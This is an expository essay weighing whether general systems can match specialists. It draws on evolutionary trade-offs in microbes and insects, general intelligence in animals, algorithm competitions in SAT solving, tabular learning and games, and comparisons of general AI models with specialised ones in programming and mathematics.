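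Trade-offs can arise from limited energy, because energy an organism uses for one trait is unavailable for others. For example, *The stagnation paradox* mentions that parents of very large broods have difficulty surviving to breed again. Without such limits, natural selection would improve every trait at once and produce a "Darwinian demon", an imaginary organism that maximises every component of fitness. *The role of telomeres in the mechanisms and evolution of life-history trade-offs* describes it as having infinite fecundity and an infinite lifespan. No such organism exists, because growth, reproduction and repair all use the same limited supply of energy.

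The optimists don't need anything as extreme as the demon. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* describes a closer comparison, a "perfect generalist" that does better than any rival at every site. Organisms rarely, if ever, meet this ideal, at least for long.

The other possible trade-off is genetic. A gene variant that helps an insect feed on one plant may harm it on another, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. Suppose ten genes each have two variants, one that adds a point of fitness on oak and removes a point on birch, and one that does the reverse. An insect with all ten oak variants scores 10 on oak and −10 on birch. A generalist with five of each scores 0 on both, so on each tree it is less fit than that tree's specialist.

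A well-known 1988 review by Futuyma and Moreno described this as the usual genetic explanation for specialists, but suggested that such trade-offs might not be common. The idea resembles Kelly's Swiss army knife. Remold's *Experimental evolution of host-switching and emergence of new viruses* quotes the ecologist Robert MacArthur, who in 1972 called the idea a profound assumption about "the perfectibility of tools".

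Even when generality does reduce fitness in each environment, generalists may still outcompete specialists. Visher and Boots report that in models of a parasite with two possible hosts, specialists evolve when a generalist would be less than half as fit on either host as that host's specialist. Suppose each specialist scores 100 on its own host and 0 on the other, and a generalist scores 60 on both. If all three meet the two hosts equally often, the generalist averages 60 and each specialist averages 50. The generalist can spread even though it is less fit on each host than that host's specialist. So Hoel's prediction that specialists would drive out an adequate generalist doesn't follow from trade-offs alone.

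### Looking for trade-offs in families

To test the genetic explanation, biologists raise siblings on different plants. If the variants that help on one plant are harmful on another, families that do well on the first should do badly on the second. But Forister and colleagues report that the correlation between families' performance on different plants is nearly always positive or indistinguishable from zero. Families seem to differ mainly in general vigour.

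Goldfeder and colleagues cite Forister and colleagues for the claim that a generalist never has the ideal combination of traits for any one environment. But Forister and colleagues present this as the traditional assumption, and conclude that simple genetic trade-offs are either rare or hard to detect.

Trade-offs may well be hard to detect. A few genes could prevent a population from being best on two plants, but their effect could be hidden by the many other differences between families. Most studies have also looked only at young insects. In one species of leaf-mining fly, the adults' choice of plant made sense only when researchers counted how many eggs the adults themselves could produce.

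Unequal resources can also hide a trade-off. Suppose one insect has 10 units of energy and spends 5 on coping with each of two plants, while another has 20 units and spends 12 on one plant and 8 on the other. The second insect does better on both plants, so a survey of such insects would find that those that do better on one plant also tend to do better on the other. But neither insect could spend more on one plant without spending less on the other. A correlation among individuals with unequal resources therefore can't show what would happen if their resources were equal, which is the comparison that matters for AI.

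### Letting microbes evolve

Experimental evolution is a more direct test for trade-offs. Researchers divide one population into several, let each evolve under different conditions, and then compare them all in every condition. Microbes and viruses suit this method because they go through many generations in a few weeks.

Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, evolved a microscopic mosquito parasite on four genetically uniform lines of its host. Some parasites evolved on a single line, and others on a mixture of the four or on each in turn. After 13 generations, the specialists were the most infective on their own line and the least infective on the others. On every line, the generalists were less infective than that line's specialists but more infective than the other specialists.

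*Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach outcomes* reports a similar disadvantage in yeast. Yeast that evolved under fluctuating conditions were less fit in both an ordinary growth medium and chemical stress than yeast that had evolved in only one of them. This happened even when the stress was copper, although adapting to copper alone had not made yeast less fit elsewhere. Generalists can therefore be less fit than specialists even where researchers find no direct trade-off between the environments.

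An experiment with viruses had a different result. Turner and Elena (2000), in *Cost of host radiation in an RNA virus*, grew vesicular stomatitis virus for 100 generations. Some populations grew only in human HeLa cells, some only in dog kidney cells, and others alternated between the two. According to Visher and Boots, viruses kept on one type of cell showed a trade-off between the two, but those that alternated became fitter on both.

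Temperature experiments also give conflicting results. *Adaptation to Fluctuating Temperatures in an RNA Virus* describes a virus that infects bacteria, which adapted to 43°C and became worse at 30°C. Populations that alternated between the two temperatures ended up much like those kept at 43°C, apparently because surviving the heat mattered more than the loss at 30°C. But when other researchers alternated vesicular stomatitis virus between 29°C and 37°C, it improved at both.

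An improvement on both hosts shows that a generalist can beat its own ancestors, but not necessarily that it can match the best specialists, so it is weaker evidence for the optimists than it may seem. A poorly adapted population can improve in many ways that help everywhere, but it may later run out of them. Visher and Boots describe work on yeast that found a limit beyond which improving one metabolic function meant worsening another. Many genotypes were still well short of that limit. In a separate experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, generalists at first adapted to several foods as quickly as specialists did, but fell behind over longer periods.

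A meta-analysis by Bono and colleagues, which Visher and Boots summarise, fits this account. Trade-offs appeared more often in longer experiments, and more often in populations that lived in one environment than in those that lived in several. If a specialist never meets a second host, selection does not remove mutations that would be harmful there. So some of the trade-offs in specialists may reflect the loss of abilities that selection was not maintaining.

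The number of environments also matters. When researchers adapted an *E. coli* virus to new strains of the bacterium, the virus that had to infect two strains became fitter than the one that had to infect three, according to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*. Most of the generalists in these experiments face only two to four environments, far fewer than the number of problems that actually exist.

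### Losing what one doesn't use

A generalist can fall behind specialists even if no gene variant helps in one environment and harms in another. Suppose each generation of a parasite lives on one of two hosts, chosen at random. A gene that matters only on the first host then affects survival in only half the generations. Natural selection therefore spreads helpful variants of that gene, and removes harmful ones, more slowly than it would in a population that always lives on the first host.

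Visher and Boots note that a generalist with a proportionally larger population can be just as likely as a specialist to eventually acquire helpful mutations. But it acquires them more slowly, so it may not keep up with a host that is evolving resistance.

Specialists, by contrast, can lose abilities they no longer use. The longest-running evidence comes from populations of *E. coli* that Richard Lenski and colleagues have kept in the laboratory for tens of thousands of generations. Cooper and Lenski found that after 20,000 generations the bacteria had lost many abilities they didn't need, mostly soon after adapting to their new food. That timing suggested that the same mutations had caused both the gains and the losses.

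Leiby and Marx retested the bacteria with a different test and a wider range of nutrients. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, they report that at 20,000 generations, growth on other foods had improved more often than declined. Exceptions included the ability to use the sugar ribose, which every population lost early on. By 50,000 generations, the populations that mutated fastest had lost the most, which suggests that damage to unused genes was the main cause of the losses.

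The cause can even differ between two hosts in one experiment. *Evolutionary genomics of host adaptation in vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV)* (Remold, Rambaut and Turner, 2008) examined the viruses from Turner and Elena's experiment. According to Visher and Boots, a direct trade-off best explained the results for viruses from one type of cell, while accumulated mutations best explained the results for viruses from the other.

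This distinction matters for the sceptics' case. If a specialist bacterium is poor at using other foods only because its unused genes have decayed, its success doesn't depend on that weakness. In principle, another bacterium could use the specialist's food just as well and still be good at using the others.

### When a jack of all trades is master of all

Some generalists perform as well as specialists in environments they share. In *Understanding specialism when the jack of all trades can be the master of all*, Remold (2012) asked what kind of genetics would allow this and still explain why specialists exist. The answer depends on epistasis, meaning the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

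The following invented scores show how this could work for a virus with two hosts and three possible mutations, P, Q and R.

| Mutations | Fitness on host A | Fitness on host B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| P | 14 | 8 |
| Q | 9 | 14 |
| P and Q | 14 | 14 |
| R | 14 | 8 |
| R and Q | 9 | 14 |

Here P cancels the harm that Q does on A, so a virus with both ties with the best specialist on each host. If the effects of P and Q simply added up, that virus would score 13 on A and 12 on B, and lose to a specialist on each host.

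Specialists can still persist. A virus that lives only on A and already has P gains nothing from Q, so selection doesn't favor Q. If the virus started with R instead, adding Q would reduce its fitness on A from 14 to 9. It can't become a good generalist by adding Q, even though a good generalist is possible.

Remold concludes that interactions between mutations can explain both why some generalists lose no fitness and why specialists persist. Without interactions, mutations with opposite effects in two environments can't explain such generalists, and mutations that merely help more in one environment than in the other can't explain why specialists persist. This helps the optimists, because it means the existence of specialists doesn't prove that every generalist must be worse.

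Specialists and generalists can also live together for a long time. *The host range of generalist and specialist phages in capsule-diverse Klebsiella hosts* reports an experiment that began with 12 viruses and a diverse group of bacteria. After 69 rounds of growth, generalists were the most common in all three lines of the experiment. Several specialists had become much rarer, but two had become more common. Nine of the 12 viruses survived in every line. The specialists may have survived because they had an advantage on some hosts, though chance and competition also affected which viruses survived.

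### Mental abilities in people and animals

Fitness on different hosts is only loosely comparable to intelligence, but biologists have also looked for trade-offs in how animals process information. Forister and colleagues discuss the idea that insects, with their small nervous systems, can attend to only a few signals, which would favour specialists. Among some plant-eating insects, specialists choose better places to lay their eggs than generalists and decide faster whether to accept a plant. A general AI might similarly take longer to recognise a task than a specialised one.

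People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis of 122 sets of tests, combined 47,231 correlations. The average correlation between each pair of abilities was positive, and generally 0.3 or more on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, called *g* or general intelligence. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, puts *g*'s share of the variation in people's performance at about 40 per cent, and cites animal studies with figures from 30 to 60 per cent.

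The animal evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, consider recent studies consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but say that researchers still need to check whether the statistical factor measures it. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. With a correlation of that size, animals' scores on one task account for about 3 per cent of the variation in their scores on another.

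The two sets of figures are compatible because animal studies often use few tasks. If n tasks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the share of variation that the main factor explains is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.185, this share is about 35 per cent. With no correlation, it would still be 20 per cent. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports shares of 38 to 43 per cent for mice on five tasks, which would require an average correlation of only about 0.23 to 0.29. With 20 tests, a share of 40 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.37.

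Pheasants show how weak the pattern can be. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* compared four abilities in these birds. The six estimated correlations between them ranged from −0.17 to 0.24, and two were negative. The main factor explained 35 per cent of the variation, not far above the 25 per cent that four unrelated abilities would give.

Positive correlations still count against strong trade-offs, but they may arise because healthier or better-fed individuals do well on everything, just as the insect with 20 units of energy did well on both plants. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* adds that *g* describes a population, not how general any individual is. If every bird in a flock had only two skills, and the better birds were better at both, the flock would have a strong general factor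 even though each bird was very narrow. The same caution applies to a general factor in AI models' scores.

Comparisons between species give clearer examples of specialists winning. In complete darkness, a bat can find and catch a flying insect by listening to the echoes of its own calls. Some blind people learn to detect objects by clicking their tongues, but nobody can catch flying insects that way. The bat's advantage is partly physical, since it makes and hears sounds too high for people, and partly mental, since its brain works out the insect's position from the echoes in a fraction of a second. Our general intelligence hasn't given us this ability, though it has allowed us to build sonar.

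### A generalist species

People are probably the best example of a generalist in nature. They live in almost every habitat on land, including deserts, rainforests, high mountains and the Arctic, even though an unclothed human body copes badly with cold. They mostly managed this by making clothes, shelters, boats and weapons and teaching their children to use them, rather than by evolving into a new species for each place.

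This shows that a single kind of brain can learn what it needs in very different environments. But a hunter who can read sea ice and find seals would probably not know where to dig for water in a desert. Each community has specialised knowledge that took generations to accumulate, and no individual has all of it. Humans can live in so many environments partly because different people can learn different skills.

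Burkart and colleagues describe a similar arrangement inside the mind. They distinguish abilities that develop automatically, with fixed content, from skills that people and other animals learn until they become automatic. Reading is an example of the second kind. They also find support for the view that social contact is essential for developing many survival skills. A general ability to learn may therefore produce specialised skills instead of replacing them.

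The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that this method has serious drawbacks for people. No individual starting from scratch could have produced our most impressive achievements, but each person must relearn much of what others already know, and language is a slow and vague way to share it. A machine could copy a learned skill exactly and combine its parts more efficiently than a group of people can. It might then have our breadth with fewer of the drawbacks, though it would still need somewhere to store the skills and some way to choose among them.

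### From organisms to machines

Evolution can only modify what already exists, and each intermediate form has to survive. The virus with mutation R is stuck for this reason, although a virus with P and Q would do as well on A and much better on B. Engineers can abandon a design and start again, so they may reach combinations that evolution can't. Some trade-offs in nature may result from the route a species happened to take, and a machine wouldn't have to share them.

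Short experiments may have the opposite bias and understate how much breadth limits performance, because poorly adapted microbes can improve in every environment at first.

Natural selection also rewards organisms for leaving descendants, whether or not they match every specialist. The generalist that scores 60 on each host can do very well without approaching 100, so the absence of Hoel's superorganism is weak evidence about what deliberate design could achieve. A developer can train an AI to match specialists, and can save a copy of a skill so that it doesn't decay from disuse. An AI could also make different trade-offs from ours. One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective suggested giving up the ability to throw stones at mammoths in exchange for better predictions of the stock market. Software can also change for each task, which a body can't do.

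Limits on energy, time and memory carry over to AI more directly. A generalist parasite spends fewer generations on each host, so selection has less opportunity to improve its performance there, much as an AI that divides its training among several tasks gets less training on each. Mutations that help on more than one host reduce the parasite's disadvantage, and knowledge that applies to more than one task does the same for the AI.

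## What contests between known algorithms show

Programmers have spent decades building rival algorithms for many kinds of problem and comparing them in public contests. Each contest covers a small part of what an AI might have to do, such as solving logic puzzles or predicting values in tables, so a loss is more informative than a win. An algorithm that loses on some logic puzzles can't be best at every real problem, but one that is best at every logic puzzle may still be useless at everything else.

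### The single best solver and the perfect selector

The single best solver is the algorithm with the best overall score on a set of problems. The perfect selector is an imaginary system that always picks the best available algorithm for each problem. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) calls it the virtual best solver and assumes it chooses instantly. The table gives invented times, in seconds, for two solvers on three problems.

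| Problem | Solver A | Solver B | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 60 |

Solver A is the single best solver, but it takes twice as long as the perfect selector, which uses B for the second problem. If A had also been fastest on that problem, the two totals would have been equal. So the gap between the single best solver and the perfect selector is zero only when one algorithm is at least as good as all the others on every problem. Otherwise, the gap measures how far the single best solver falls short of that.

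Luck can make the gap look larger than it should. Suppose a solver that makes random choices has an even chance of solving any problem, and someone enters it twice. Each entry solves about 50 of 100 problems, but the perfect selector solves about 75, even though both entries are the same solver. The gap can also be too small, because the perfect selector can choose only among algorithms that people have entered. Even a gap of zero wouldn't rule out a better specialist that nobody has built.

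### Solvers for logical satisfiability

Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The formula "A or B, and not A" is satisfiable, because A can be false and B true. Adding "and not B" makes it unsatisfiable. Engineers use satisfiability solvers to check computer chip designs and look for errors in software. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, so a solver needs shortcuts, and different shortcuts work well on different formulas.

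The SAT Competition compares these solvers every year. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports on 26 solvers that had up to 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas. A solver called AE-Kissat-MAB won overall by solving 327. It solved 173 satisfiable formulas, ten more than the runner-up in that category, but only 154 unsatisfiable ones. CaDiCaL won the unsatisfiable category with 161. The two categories require different work, because a single suitable assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but proving it unsatisfiable means ruling out every assignment.

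One solver can win both categories, as Kissat did in 2024 according to *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a University of Freiburg page by Kissat's developers. A solver can win overall and still lose on many formulas, although *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) notes that people often see the winner of such a competition as the single best algorithm for its problem. In 2020, 48 solvers together solved 316 of the 400 formulas, while the winner solved 264 and was the fastest on only 39.

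Part of that gap comes from unequal resources, because the perfect selector could draw on 48 solvers with 5,000 seconds each. But two well-chosen solvers splitting 5,000 seconds equally would have solved 278 formulas, 14 more than the winner solved in the same time, although someone would have had to know in advance which two to choose.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) is a related contest whose problems add arithmetic conditions, such as 5x + 8y + z ≤ 10, where each variable is 0 or 1. For some problems a solver only has to determine whether all the conditions can hold at once, and for others it has to find the best solution that meets them. A solver called Local-PB won both main tracks but was well behind the perfect selector in each.

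| Contest | Problems | Solved by the single best solver | Solved by the perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 2020 | 400 | 264 | 316 |
| Can the conditions hold? 2026 | 492 | 399 | 464 |
| Find the best solution, 2026 | 585 | 369 | 444 |

In all three contests, the single best solver solved between 83 and 86 per cent as many problems as the perfect selector. The 2026 figures may overstate the gap, because the perfect selector seems to include a few solvers that could use 16 processor cores at once.

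A solver near the bottom of the rankings can still be the best one for some problems. In the 2025 contest, Sat4j CP came last among the general-purpose solvers at deciding whether conditions could hold. Yet it solved nine problems that the two solvers contributing most to the perfect selector both failed to solve, according to the Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *Benchmarks selection*. The 2026 contest also included a specialist, DivingFalconSolver, which handles only "market split" problems. It finished last after attempting 9 of the 585 problems and solving 5, but that rank doesn't measure how good it is at market split problems.

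The ranking of the best solvers can reverse between closely related kinds of problem. SMT-COMP is an annual contest for programs that solve formulas about things like computer arithmetic and memory. In its *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025), cvc5 solved 952 of the 1,040 problems about binary numbers of fixed length, and Bitwuzla solved 839. In its *AUFBV (Single Query Track)* (2025), where the problems also involve arrays and unspecified functions, Bitwuzla solved 528 of 761 and cvc5 solved only 214. The ranking also depends on the time limit, since a third solver, YicesQS, won on the binary-number problems when solvers had 24 seconds per problem instead of 1,200.

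Researchers can also produce such reversals on purpose. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) describes a search for small formulas that would take three particular solvers as long as possible to solve. One of the reported formulas took even the fastest of the three 12 seconds. A fourth solver, march, which uses a different method, solved each of the two hardest formulas in less than a second. Droste, Jansen and Wegener had proved that simple problems can defeat any given black-box search method, and in this case a solver that could easily solve the hard problems already existed.

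The best solvers keep improving. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents repeatedly rewrite solvers from the 2024 competition and test each version on that year's formulas. The best new solver solved 347 of the 2025 formulas, which the agents had never seen, while the 2025 winner solved 334 on the same hardware. The 2026 rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, give separate awards to solvers that AI has written or tuned.

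A better winner doesn't always mean a smaller gap, however. The gap narrows if a rival had already solved the 13 extra formulas, but it stays the same if nobody had, because the perfect selector then gains 13 as well. Totals from different years can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because the formulas change. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group that entered the contest, the winner of the main track in 2026 solved only 276 formulas, but it faced a new set.

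### Learners for tables of data

Tables of data come from medicine, banking, manufacturing and many other fields, so they are a good test of whether one learner can do well everywhere. Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues tried 179 methods on 121 datasets in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (2014). The best overall was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On average it reached 94.1 per cent of the highest accuracy any method achieved on the same dataset. But its average rank was about 33rd out of 179, so on a typical dataset many methods did slightly better.

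In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets, which they picked by hand from 1,053 to represent real prediction tasks. The winner depended on how they ran the contest. When they tuned each method and kept its best version, the winner was CatBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. When they combined several tuned versions of each method, a neural network called TabM came first. On datasets with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFNv2 beat both. A combination of all the methods did better than any single one.

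TabPFNv2 is a neural network that its developers pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. It can use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels without further training. This makes it a generalist among learners for tables, while a method that researchers tune for each dataset is closer to a specialist. TabPFNv2's success on small tables therefore supports the optimists' view.

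In June 2026, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues published a harder test, *Beyond IID*, which compared 11 methods on 142 datasets, including very large tables and tables with long text. Pretrained models were clearly the best on half of the datasets, tied with the best conventional method on another fifth, and clearly lost on the remaining 42. The most frequent winner, a pretrained model called TabICLv2, came first on only 19 per cent of the datasets.

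Purucker and colleagues then looked for what the datasets on which the pretrained models lost had in common. Only two properties mattered after they accounted for the others: having more than 100,000 rows of training data, and requiring predictions about a new group, such as patients at a hospital missing from the training data. The researchers tuned the conventional methods for each dataset but used the pretrained models unchanged, so tuning the pretrained models might have recovered some of the losses. Several of the researchers develop pretrained models, which makes it less likely that the test was biased against such models.

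*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, ranks the company's new model first on seven benchmarks. Combinations of tuned neural networks still led on large tables and on predictions about new groups or later dates, but their lead had shrunk by September. On tables with no more than 100,000 rows, the new model matched them even for new groups and later dates. Its most accurate version still beat the closest pretrained rival in only 57 per cent of the TabArena tests.

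In *TabAbax* (October 2026), Cheng, Gao and colleagues compared each of 99 entries on TabArena's leaderboard with a perfect selector, which uses the best method for each dataset. The selector's error was on average 17.11 per cent lower than that of LightGBM, a tree-based method that had been among the top three in 2025. It was only 4.39 per cent lower than that of the new leader, a pretrained model called Kumo-Tabular.

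Even so, Kumo-Tabular did not win on every dataset, and its average rank was only 6.2. Lower-ranked models often beat higher-ranked ones. Cheng and colleagues' own model, 11th overall, beat each of the leading systems on between 13 and 42 per cent of the datasets. Some of these wins are probably luck, because with 99 entries, many of them versions of the same method, one or another will often win by chance.

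### Playing many video games

*Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2016) compared programs from a contest in which the entrants don't know the games in advance. Each program, or controller, can try moves in a simulator but has only 40 milliseconds to choose one. Some games were easy for nearly all the controllers, and others were too hard for nearly all of them. No controller was best across the whole collection. The researchers suggested choosing a controller to suit the features of each game.

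A controller that looks a few dozen moves ahead does well in a shooting game, where points come quickly. It can do badly in a puzzle where the player pushes boxes into place, because the reward may come only after hundreds of moves and an early mistake can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

Badia and colleagues (2020) introduced Agent57, the first agent to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection. An earlier agent, MuZero, had a higher average score but fell below the human standard on six of the games. Each agent therefore beat the other on some games.

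Hafner and colleagues (2025) went further in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* with Dreamer, an algorithm that used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. It outperformed specialised methods across them, though mostly in comparisons of averages. Agent57 and Dreamer also had easier conditions than the 2016 contest, since both practise each game at length before the test. Dreamer also trains a separate network for each task. These results show that one learning method can suit many games, but not that one trained player is best at all of them. Large pretrained models that play many games without separate training for each are a further step towards a general player.

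### Strategies that beat one another in a cycle

Games against opponents may have no best strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, each choice loses to one of the others, so a player who always makes the same choice can be beaten.

In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can beat a random player on average, but a random player isn't best against every opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, it wins a third of the rounds and loses a third, while a player who always chooses paper wins every round. Similarly, in poker, a strategy that is safe against everyone usually wins less from a weak player than a strategy designed to exploit that player's mistakes. If each opponent counts as a separate problem, a specialist can do better on one of them than a player that nobody can beat.

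In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) asked how common such cycles are in games that people play. They examined nine two-player games, including noughts and crosses, Go and StarCraft II. For each game, they took a collection of strategies and found a mixture that nothing else in the collection could beat on average. They set aside the strategies in that mixture as the top layer, then repeated the process with the rest. A layer with one strategy has no cycle, while a large layer contains many strategies that beat one another.

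The layers were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top and bottom, which gives the spinning top its shape. There are many ways to be a fairly good player, each with its own weaknesses, but the best players have few weaknesses left to exploit. Consistently losing to everyone is also difficult, so there are few strategies at the bottom. Czarnecki and colleagues looked at samples of strategies rather than every possible one, so they may have missed cycles near the top.

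Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo, yet an amateur can beat them, and KataGo easily beats amateurs. KataGo was therefore part of a cycle, even though it was near the top by ordinary measures of strength. Its weakness was discovered only when someone trained a program specifically to find it.

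Cycles need not continue all the way to perfect play. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, for example, never loses, so it can't be part of a cycle. But nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play in games as complex as Go.

### Which gaps are likely to last?

The gaps depend partly on which problems the organisers choose, and organisers want problems that separate the entrants. A formula that every solver finishes in a second is useless for ranking them. According to the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* page, each team in the main track must submit 20 new formulas, at least ten of which should take an older solver, MiniSat, more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. The organisers of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition limited easy problems to 20 per cent of the set in 2026, although 35.5 per cent of the available problems about whether conditions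 can hold were easy. They closed by advising readers not to take the rankings too seriously.

Suppose all solvers tie on 80 problems out of 100 and differ on the other 20. If the organisers remove 60 of the ties, the solvers differ on half the problems instead of a fifth. Contests that remove ties therefore exaggerate how often the choice of solver matters in ordinary use. But the winner's losses are real, since those problems exist whether or not a contest includes them. TabArena's organisers chose datasets for realism rather than difficulty, and no method was best on all of those either.

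Gaps often shrink because one program adopts what its rivals do well. For example, all the winners in the main track of the 2020 SAT Competition regularly ran a second kind of search alongside their main one. Pretrained models have reduced the gap on tables by learning from a wide range of artificial examples. Automatic selectors can also recover much of what a single algorithm loses. In *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), a program that chose among solvers for that problem closed about 66 to 73 per cent of the gap. The remaining gap on very large tables may shrink too, since it comes at least partly from the limit on how many rows a pretrained model can take in at once.

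Gaps that depend on time may be harder to remove. A solver that analyzes a problem before starting will do well when it has 20 minutes, but a simpler solver may finish first on a problem that takes only a few seconds. Gaps in competitive games can be permanent, because in a game like rock, paper, scissors no strategy is best against every opponent.

The contests support the sceptics' claim about the algorithms that exist today. No algorithm in any of these fields is best on every problem, even when compared only with the other entrants. But the contests also support the optimists, because a general method now leads on average and its shortfall has dropped from 17 per cent to 4. That shortfall could eventually reach zero, or specialists could keep a small advantage however good the general methods become.

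## How general AI models compare with specialists

Each algorithm in those contests handles one kind of problem. Large AI models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude handle many kinds, including programming, mathematics and chess, so researchers can compare a single system with specialists in several fields.

The conditions of a test can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an extreme example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's own software ran the test, but 62.7 per cent with software that treats every company's models alike. A fair comparison therefore requires the same testing software, outside tools and resource budget.

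### Programming contests

OpenAI compared a generalist and a specialist from the same family of models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The specialist, o1-ioi, was the general model o1 adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

OpenAI gave o1 extra training on programming problems. Engineers then designed a strategy for using its answers. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on 256 test inputs it had also written, and grouped the programs that produced the same outputs. It ranked the groups with a scoring formula that the engineers had tuned on problems from earlier years. The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, beginning with the hardest parts.

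The generalist was o3, a later model with no hand-made strategy for programming. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to write. Both systems could run code to check their work. OpenAI also tested the models on simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers.

| Test | o1 | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 1,673 | 2,214 | 2,724 |
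| IOI 2024, points out of 600 | not reported | 213 | 395.64 |

o3's score would have earned a gold medal at the IOI, which required about 360 points. o1-ioi scored far below that. During training, o3 learned on its own to check its solutions, often by writing a slow but simple program that gave reliable answers and comparing them with the answers from its faster program.

The generalist, o3, clearly beat the specialist, o1-ioi, but the two did not have equal resources. OpenAI used far more computation to train o3 than o1. The o3 model also had more recent training data, and it attempted the IOI problems after the event, while o1-ioi competed live. However, o3 wrote far fewer programs per problem.

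The same results show that specialising improved a given model. Extra training raised o1's Codeforces rating from 1,673 to 1,807, and the full strategy raised it to 2,214. At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points, whereas choosing 50 of its programs at random would have earned an average of 156. OpenAI did not report how much the same treatment would have improved o3, so the study shows that a new generalist beat an older specialist, not that it beat the best specialist OpenAI could have built at the time.

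Later work suggests that specialising still helps. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a strategy much like o1-ioi's with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. It became the first such model to reach the gold-medal standard at an IOI. In September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* described a full process for turning language models into contest specialists, using selected problems, artificial examples and further training. Even when a new general model beats older specialists, developers can use it to build a new specialist.

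### One set of settings for many tasks

Dreamer is general in a different way from o3. It used the same settings on more than 150 tasks but learned each one from scratch, without outside tools or knowledge from the other tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an early version of the Dreamer paper, lists a single learning rate, batch size and memory capacity for tasks that range from 2D video games to 3D control.

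Programmers normally have to adjust such settings, partly because the numbers in different tasks have very different sizes. Dreamer reduces the problem by replacing a large or small number x with

sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

A reward of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 becomes about 6.9, so the same learning rate can suit both games that award single points and games that award thousands. According to Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, which takes a long series of steps.

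But the settings that worked everywhere weren't the best for Minecraft. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that Dreamer only occasionally succeeds in the diamond task, perhaps because it can't remember enough of what happened earlier. *HarmonyDream* (2023) found another weakness, in how Dreamer learns to predict both what it will see and what reward it will receive. A picture consists of thousands of numbers and a reward is only one, so errors in predicting the picture can dominate the training. Automatically balancing the two tasks greatly improved Dreamer's results in Minecraft and also helped it control simulated robot arms. Because the correction isn't specific to Minecraft, it made Dreamer a better generalist.

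A single network that plays many games is a stricter test. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Zolna and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network, Gato, to imitate specialists on 604 tasks, including video games, conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of them. That was impressive breadth for a network with 1.2 billion parameters, but half is well below the score needed to match a specialist.

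### Mathematics

In mathematics, general models overtook specialists within about a year. Two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A general model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points on the 2025 problems. Both read the problems in English and kept to the contest's time limits, and OpenAI's model used no tools.

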